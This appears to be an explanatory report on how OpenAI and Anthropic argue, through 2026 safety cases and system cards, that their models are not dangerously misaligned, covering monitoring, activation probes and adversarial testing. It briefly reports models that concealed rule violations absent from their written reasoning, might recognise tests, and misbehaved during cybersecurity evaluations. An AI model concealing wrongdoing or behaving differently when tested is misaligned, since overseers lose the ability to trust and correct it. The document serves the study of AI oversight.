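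OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the company treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage when a model learns from rewards, and not deployment, so they don't address whether a model will be honest in untested use.

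By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also stated that OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and so relies heavily on security and on restricted environments during research. OpenAI describes three kinds of evidence it uses to measure alignment: fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents' searches for ways to make a model misbehave. All three mainly concern what models do and write. OpenAI plans to make the adversarial search a core source of evidence for its safety cases, and it warns that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

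Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the closest of these documents to a premise-by-premise argument. It claims that severe misalignment that is present everywhere but unnoticed is very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how the company trained the models in question, and an alignment assessment. It argues separately that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. None of its eight main claims is that a known mechanism keeps the models honest. Several of the limitations it lists would also apply to a verified mechanism: propensities might change suddenly with scale, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find than expected.

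Anthropic uses internal evidence about honesty mostly to find suspicious cases. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists internal representations of concealment and rule violation that were active while the model did something wrong, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. The companion notes, *Section 4b*, describe an automated system that sampled transcripts from training and flagged them using internal features for concepts such as deception. OpenAI similarly uses activation probes as the first and cheapest layer of its runtime monitoring, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

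The overall risk judgements in the 2026 system cards depend heavily on behaviour and on comparisons between models. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and showed no new concerning alignment properties. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, attributing the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low and referred to the August report for the argument.
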